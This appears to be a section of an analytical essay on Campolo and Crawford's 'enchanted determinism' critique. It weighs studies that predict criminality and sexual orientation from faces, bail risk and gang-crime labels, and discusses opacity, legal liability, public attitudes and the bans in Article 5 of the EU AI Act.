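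Wu and Zhang hope that their figure of 4.2% will reassure their critics, and they say they strongly oppose any practical use of the method. But that figure is nearly twelve times their base rate, so a police force might find the method tempting even though it would flag almost 7,000 innocent men.

### The charge of pseudoscience

Crawford made her remark about "literal phrenology" within days of the paper's release. In The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016), she said that the paper just used machine learning "instead of calipers", and called it "dangerous pseudoscience". She also warned against using machine learning to make "spurious correlations" at a time when police were adopting body cameras and predictive systems.

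Judging character from the face is strictly called physiognomy, not phrenology, which concerns the skull. Wu and Zhang had used the word "physiognomy" themselves but later regretted it, explaining that it was the closest English translation for a Chinese folk practice.

The historical comparison still has some substance. Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century Italian doctor, measured criminals' faces because he believed that criminals were born, not made. Bowyer and colleagues note that his work lost credibility because he had no valid control groups. The control group is also the weakest part of Wu and Zhang's study. The Next Web (2021) traces the search for criminal features to Francis Galton, who overlaid photographs of people in one category to find what their faces had in common. Wu and Zhang also made average faces of criminals and non-criminals, though they argued that there is no single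 typical criminal face.

Campolo and Crawford both worked on the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017). The report cites an essay by Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov that likened systems that predict criminality from faces to physiognomy, and calls the comparison "compelling". This takes up one sentence in a passage on racial bias in police technology. Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov later offered grooming and camera angle as explanations for the results of the study of sexual orientation.

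Calling a system pseudoscience means saying that it cannot do what its makers claim, but in 2020 Campolo and Crawford object to systems that do succeed, at least on their makers' own tests. If a classifier could predict which men had convictions even when all of them were photographed in the same room with the same expression, Crawford's charge of spurious correlation would be much weaker. The 2020 objection would still apply, because the labels would still record decisions by police and courts, and the men would still have no say in how anyone used their scores.

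Wu and Zhang's study is open to both criticisms, since it scored well on its own test but probably didn't detect what they said it did. The response to it fits poorly with the idea that enchanted talk discourages questions, because critics attacked the paper almost at once. Calling Bullshit stresses that people can see what is wrong without examining the algorithm, just by asking where the photographs came from.

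### Predicting what a defendant will do

The bail study addresses a much narrower question. After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant until trial. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, judges weigh the risk that the defendant will not return to court and the risk that the defendant will commit a crime in the meantime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program could predict these risks better than judges do. Their main data came from New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the first risk, so their main outcome was a missed court date.

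They used boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of questions, such as whether they have missed court before. Boosting builds many small trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. This is machine learning but not deep learning, so Campolo and Crawford are wrong to list the study among applications of deep learning. Part of their worry still applies, because a person cannot easily follow how so many trees combine to produce a prediction.

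Such a program is hard to test fairly because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues made use of the way courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, so the researchers could see how those people behaved. They could then take the defendants whom lenient judges had released, use the program to select which of them to jail, and compare the result with the record of stricter judges.

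In one simulation, the program cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without a rise in crime. "Crime" mainly means missed court dates, but *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the published version, reports reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. It also reports that the program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. The working paper describes similar results in a national dataset. These figures are estimates of what would have happened, and no judge in the study used the program.

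Campolo and colleagues described this work more favourably in 2017. They wrote that the study "showed" that judges could jail fewer people before trial by using a machine learning algorithm to predict future crimes more accurately. They correctly called it machine learning. Their cautions included the problem that only released defendants have a chance to reoffend, and a legal scholar's warning that risk scores can lend statistical correlations an "aura of scientific reliability". Campolo and Crawford's 2020 article presents the study as an example of deep learning at its "most deterministic" and doesn't mention the results.

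Anyone can check a prediction about whether a released defendant will miss a court date, because the prediction covers a known period and a clerk records any absence. Wu and Zhang don't tie the label "criminal" to any period. If one of their 1,126 non-criminals robbed a shop the following year, it would be unclear whether his label had been wrong all along.

Campolo and Crawford call everything predicted in their examples an "identity". The word suits Wu and Zhang's category much better than it suits a missed court date, which is an event. The distinction between identity and event is less clear for a new arrest, because an arrest also depends on where the police are looking.

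### Labelling a crime as gang-related

The gang study uses neural networks to classify crimes rather than people. In *Partially Generative Neural Networks for Gang Crime Classification with Partial Information*, Seo, Chan and colleagues (2018) used Los Angeles police records from 2014 to 2016 to try to identify gang-related homicides, robberies and aggravated assaults before the police had finished investigating. Officers in the gang division normally classify these crimes by hand.

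During training, the program receives a few basic facts about each crime, such as the weapon and the number of suspects, together with an officer's written account. It learns to use the facts to produce a numerical substitute for the account. When a new crime has no written account, the program produces the substitute and uses it to classify the crime.

The substitute cannot contain anything new about that crime. It reflects what officers tended to write about similar crimes, so the program may label a robbery gang-related partly because of accounts of other robberies. Campolo and Crawford don't describe this problem, but it is a clear case of what they call flattening.

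According to a news report reposted by The Living Library, the program made close to 30% fewer errors than a simpler version without this step. The researchers had not yet compared it with trained officers. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure here. Officers had marked only about 16% of the 68,065 crimes of these three types as gang-related, so a program that never gave that label would be right about 84% of the time.

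Campolo and Crawford object that gang databases are inaccurate and biased, but the newspaper article they cite is about Chicago. The study itself contains better evidence against the labels. Seo and colleagues explain that police call a crime gang-related if there is any evidence that the suspect *or the victim* belongs to a gang, or if the crime fits the usual pattern of gang activity. One sign of that pattern is that the crime took place in or near a gang's territory. The police, and then the program, could therefore label a crime as gang-related because of who the victim was or where it happened, even if the person who committed it had no connection to a gang.

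## Does talk of magic shield the makers of these systems from responsibility?

Campolo and Crawford explain well why people struggle to challenge a classifier that nobody understands, but they don't document any maker who escaped responsibility by calling a system magical. American courts have since become less willing to excuse AI companies, and the European Union has banned some of the classifications that Campolo and Crawford worried about. But someone harmed by an opaque model may still find it hard to prove what went wrong.

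### How mystery could protect a maker

Campolo and Crawford's political argument uses both halves of enchanted determinism. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its answers, its makers can respond to complaints by asking how they could have known. If the system is also believed to be more accurate than people, anyone who disputes an answer seems to be favoring a human guess over a better method.

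That makes it hard for the person classified to contest the decision. If a lender turns a woman down because it has the wrong figure for her income, she can send in her payslips. But if the lender tells her only that a very accurate model scored her as a bad risk, she doesn't know what to correct. She also can't tell whether the model treats other people like her in the same way, which matters most to Campolo and Crawford. They argue that people fight discrimination by first showing how it affects different groups, and that when a model hides those differences, it is "difficult to know where or how to make demands for justice".

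Some of this doesn't depend on magic, or even on deep learning. A lender that keeps a simple formula secret leaves the woman in the same position. Outsiders can also sometimes find discrimination without seeing inside the model, by comparing its results for different groups. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes an American health algorithm that gave sicker Black patients less access to extra care than white patients. The fault lay in the designers' choice to make it predict past healthcare costs instead of health needs. Researchers could identify that choice, but they needed records on many patients, which a single applicant or defendant doesn't have.

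### Who the categories leave out

Campolo and Crawford also object to the categories. Wang and Kosinski's study allowed for two genders and two sexual orientations and used only white faces. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to remove all other faces, which Campolo and Crawford call "data cleaning as racial exclusion".

Campolo and Crawford connect this with the work of Simone Browne, whose 2015 book on surveillance describes the "prototypical whiteness" of technologies such as facial recognition. Browne means that designers treat being white, male, young and able-bodied as the standard. Designers also assume that race and gender are clear-cut, so the machine seems to discover divisions that the designers built into it.

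In their note to critics, Wang and Kosinski reply that leaving people out of a study neither denies that they exist nor undermines the result for those included. This reply is correct but limited. Researchers also have an ordinary reason to study one racial group at a time, since a classifier might otherwise rely on a difference in racial make-up between the gay and straight samples.

They also expect the result to hold for other ethnicities, because similar biological, developmental and cultural factors would apply. This is much less certain, since Leuner's results with a more diverse set of photographs differed from theirs, and a cue such as a baseball cap is unlikely to mean the same thing in every country.

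The categories matter more once somebody uses a classifier. A government scanning a crowd can't leave out bisexual people, as a researcher can with a dataset, so the program would score each of them on a scale from straight to gay. Adding more categories and faces would fix that fault, but it would also make the program better at surveillance. For such reasons, some critics want to abandon certain systems instead of repairing them. Meredith Whittaker, a co-author of a report by the AI Now Institute, said that people need to "look beyond technical fixes for social problems", according to a press extract posted by the institute.

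### Publishing as a warning

Wang and Kosinski never claimed that they couldn't have known what their work might lead to. They say that the results disturbed them and that they spent a long time deciding whether to publish. They concluded that policymakers and gay people needed a warning, because governments and companies were already using tools meant to infer intimate traits from faces. They cite press reports and patents as evidence.

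They add that the study gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy, since it used off-the-shelf software, public photographs and standard methods. They also cite as a precedent a 2013 study by Kosinski, which showed that Facebook "likes" reveal intimate traits. They say Facebook stopped making likes publicly visible within a few weeks of its publication.

Campolo and Crawford reply that Wang and Kosinski's reasoning turns possibility into permission: if something can be done, it is a risk, and if it is a risk, somebody should do it and publish. The technical success then draws attention away from whether anyone should judge sexuality from a face at all. This is a little unfair, because Wang and Kosinski's note does discuss the danger to gay people at some length. But they conclude that even good laws probably can't protect privacy, so gay people's safety will have to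 depend on human rights and a tolerant society. That treats the spread of the technology as unstoppable, although their own Facebook example suggests that a company can change course quickly under pressure.

Sarah Myers West, a co-author of the AI Now report, made a more practical objection. She told reporters that researchers say they only want to show how frightening such systems can be, and then describe "in explicit detail" how to build one. West also called the systems pseudoscience. Instructions for building something that doesn't work are less dangerous, but her two complaints are still consistent, because police who trust a bad classifier can arrest people based on its output.

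Leuner's thesis gives some support to both sides. Leuner, a master's student, repeated the procedure, so the paper did work as a set of instructions. He could do this partly because, as Wang and Kosinski say, the methods were ordinary. They probably helped would-be abusers most by showing that the method worked well enough to be worth trying, and they couldn't have issued the warning without revealing this. They could have withheld some of the steps, but that would have made the result harder to check.

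### Has anybody escaped responsibility this way?

Campolo and Crawford's evidence is what researchers and journalists say about deep learning. They put "how could we have known?" in brackets and don't attribute it to anyone. They don't name any lawsuit, inquiry or scandal in which that answer worked.

Wang and Kosinski are a poor example of makers using talk of magic to avoid responsibility. Two American advocacy groups, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, condemned their study in a press release that Wang and Kosinski call irresponsible. When Wang and Kosinski do deflect blame, they write, "We did not build a privacy-invading tool," and say that they studied technology others already used. Other researchers had built the deep network, a dating site had published the photographs, and the regression was a textbook method. When so many people contribute to a system, it can become unclear who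 is responsible, even if nobody mentions magic.

The excuse of ignorance is also weakest for the kind of classifier Campolo and Crawford discuss. A team that trains a program to sort people into gay and straight can't claim that the sorting was unexpected. The excuse is more plausible for side effects, such as a high error rate in a group on which the developers never tested the program.

Hilbert turns this into a general argument. Every machine learning system, he writes, begins with a goal that a person specified, and people then choose the data, the setting and the safeguards. He compares a chatbot to a die with an enormous number of sides, where the manufacturer chooses the die but not which number comes up. On his account, makers are liable for a harm if their decisions made that kind of harm foreseeable, even if they couldn't have predicted the particular output.

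Hilbert thinks American courts are moving the same way. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge ruled that the federal law protecting websites from liability for what users post does not cover the companies' own design decisions. The jury awarded punitive damages against Meta and Google. Hilbert also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants. He says the court held the company liable, but the 2024 ruling only allowed the claims to go ahead. He also notes that the heads of four American agencies have declared that there is no "AI exemption" from civil rights and consumer protection law. None of this concerns faces, and the cases are few and recent, but it counts against the idea that a reputation for mystery puts AI beyond the law.

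Opacity protects makers more when a claimant has to prove fault. To win a negligence case, a claimant must show what the company should have done differently, which can be easy with a crude system. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that one hiring program automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59, and a rule like that shows up in the results. With a model that has billions of weights, the claimant may be unable to connect the harm to any particular decision the company made, and the company holds most of the evidence.

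Hilbert proposes reversing the burden of proof. If a system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume the system defective unless the company showed that it had taken adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. When several companies have contributed to a system, he suggests borrowing from American pollution-cleanup law, under which each contributor owes a share unless it can prove otherwise. Campolo and Crawford are therefore partly right about responsibility, because a maker does benefit in court when nobody can explain its model. But the maker benefits whether or not anyone has called the model magical.

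### Would an explanation be enough?

Campolo and Crawford welcome interpretability research, which tries to explain what models do, but doubt that it is enough to remedy their opacity. The features that most affect a model's output may mean nothing to a person. Explanations usually come after the fact, perhaps only once somebody has noticed a harm. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an explanation, so Campolo and Crawford ask, "interpretability for whom?" A developer looking for a bug needs a different explanation from a defendant who wants to know why a court considers him dangerous.

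Wang and Kosinski's study of sexual orientation used heatmaps, a common interpretability tool, which showed which parts of a picture affected the classifier's score but not why those parts mattered.

Interpretability research has advanced since 2020 but still explains only parts of large networks. If the tools improve, makers who don't use them to examine their models will find it harder to plead ignorance.

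Better tools still wouldn't settle whether the categories are acceptable. Suppose a man learned from a program that it had labelled a robbery gang-related because of the street where it happened. Knowing what to dispute would help him, but he would still need an official with a duty to listen to him and the power to change the label.

### Who believes in the magic?

Campolo and Crawford assume that enchanted talk affects the public as well as engineers. Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI*, surveyed 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States about an invented company whose "deep learning AI" draws conclusions from portraits. Half read that the company used these conclusions to choose advertisements, and half that it used them to select job applicants. All respondents rated eight inferences from 1 (strongly agree that the inference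 is justifiable) to 7 (strongly disagree), and gave reasons.

In all four countries, people tended to reject inferences about intelligence and trustworthiness, with average ratings of about 5, usually because they thought a portrait can't show such things or AI can't detect them. They were more willing to accept that AI could tell whether someone wore glasses (2.7 for advertising, 3.5 for hiring). Opinions varied by country, with 53% of the reasons given in Kenya being favourable, compared with 31% in Japan.

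The researchers did not ask about sexual orientation or criminality, but they did ask about intelligence and trustworthiness, which are fairly close, and most people did not seem enchanted. The paper compares countries and uses, so it can't show whether an impressive accuracy figure would have changed their minds. Scepticism alone also doesn't protect anyone, because a job applicant who thinks face-reading is nonsense can still lose the job because of it.

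Companies sometimes encourage talk of magic on purpose. *(Un)making AI Magic* cites Runway, which introduced its products under the heading "AI Magic Tools". The blog Making Science Public (2026) argues that the imagery companies chose for generative AI, and the language their executives used, contributed to enchanted determinism.

Thomasen and Kellen take the idea furthest in law. They argue that developers use claims of magic strategically to avoid legal or moral responsibility, because such claims make violent outcomes seem uncontrollable and inevitable. They also ask why a company would want the label for itself, when colonial rulers accused *other people* of magic to justify repressing them and taking their land. They answer that both uses hide what powerful people are doing and dehumanise those harmed by it. "Strategically" is stronger than Campolo and Crawford's evidence supports,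 since many of the people they quote were engineers puzzled or annoyed by their own methods.

Larsson and Viktorelius (2022), in *Reducing the contingency of the world*, complain that scholars who compare AI to magic rarely know much about magic. They don't discuss Campolo and Crawford, but they point out that belief in magic often exists alongside ordinary explanation. In a famous anthropological study of the Azande people of central Africa, villagers blamed the fatal collapse of a granary on both witchcraft and the termites that had eaten its supports. If people can hold both views at once, calling a system magical needn't stop them from asking what caused its answers.

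Larsson and Viktorelius saw something similar in a project to save fuel on cargo ships. One developer described the software to customers as "automagic" and a "crystal ball", while a manager worried that such language led customers to overestimate the software. The manager's worry supports Campolo and Crawford's argument, but it also shows that someone inside the project was resisting the talk of magic.

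Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) argue in *Competing narratives in AI ethics* that sceptical accounts of AI often blame technology for faults found in most large organisations. Judges and loan officers can also be opaque, biased and hard to challenge. Someone deciding whether to use a classifier has to compare it with human decision-makers, and Campolo and Crawford say little about how to do that.

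### What European law forbids

A legislature can ban a classification without waiting for anyone to explain it, as the EU did in Article 5 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act forbids selling or using systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their "sex life or sexual orientation", race, political opinions, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. Ullstein and colleagues point out that the ban exempts the "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", including in law enforcement. They also note that it does not cover categorisation that is only an "ancillary feature" of another service, such as a filter that lets shoppers try on a product.

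The reference to biometric data may also matter. A system built on VGG-Face's measurements of a face would surely count as using biometric data. It is less clear that the ban would cover a program that used only a few blocks of colour from a dating photograph, though Leuner found that such a program did nearly as well.

Article 5(1)(d) forbids systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit an offence "based solely on" profiling or on "assessing their personality traits and characteristics". It exempts systems that help a human assess somebody's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. A police force that used faces alone to predict who would offend would probably break this rule. Because of the word "solely", it is less clear whether the ban covers a bail program that also considers the charge and the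 defendant's record. The ban probably wouldn't cover the gang program, because it classifies crimes, not people's risk of committing them.

The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A European university could probably repeat Wang and Kosinski's study without breaking Article 5, although data protection law, which restricts the use of information about sexual orientation, would still apply. The ban would cover a company that turned the published method into a product. The Act forbids most people from following the instructions but does not address West's objection to publishing them.
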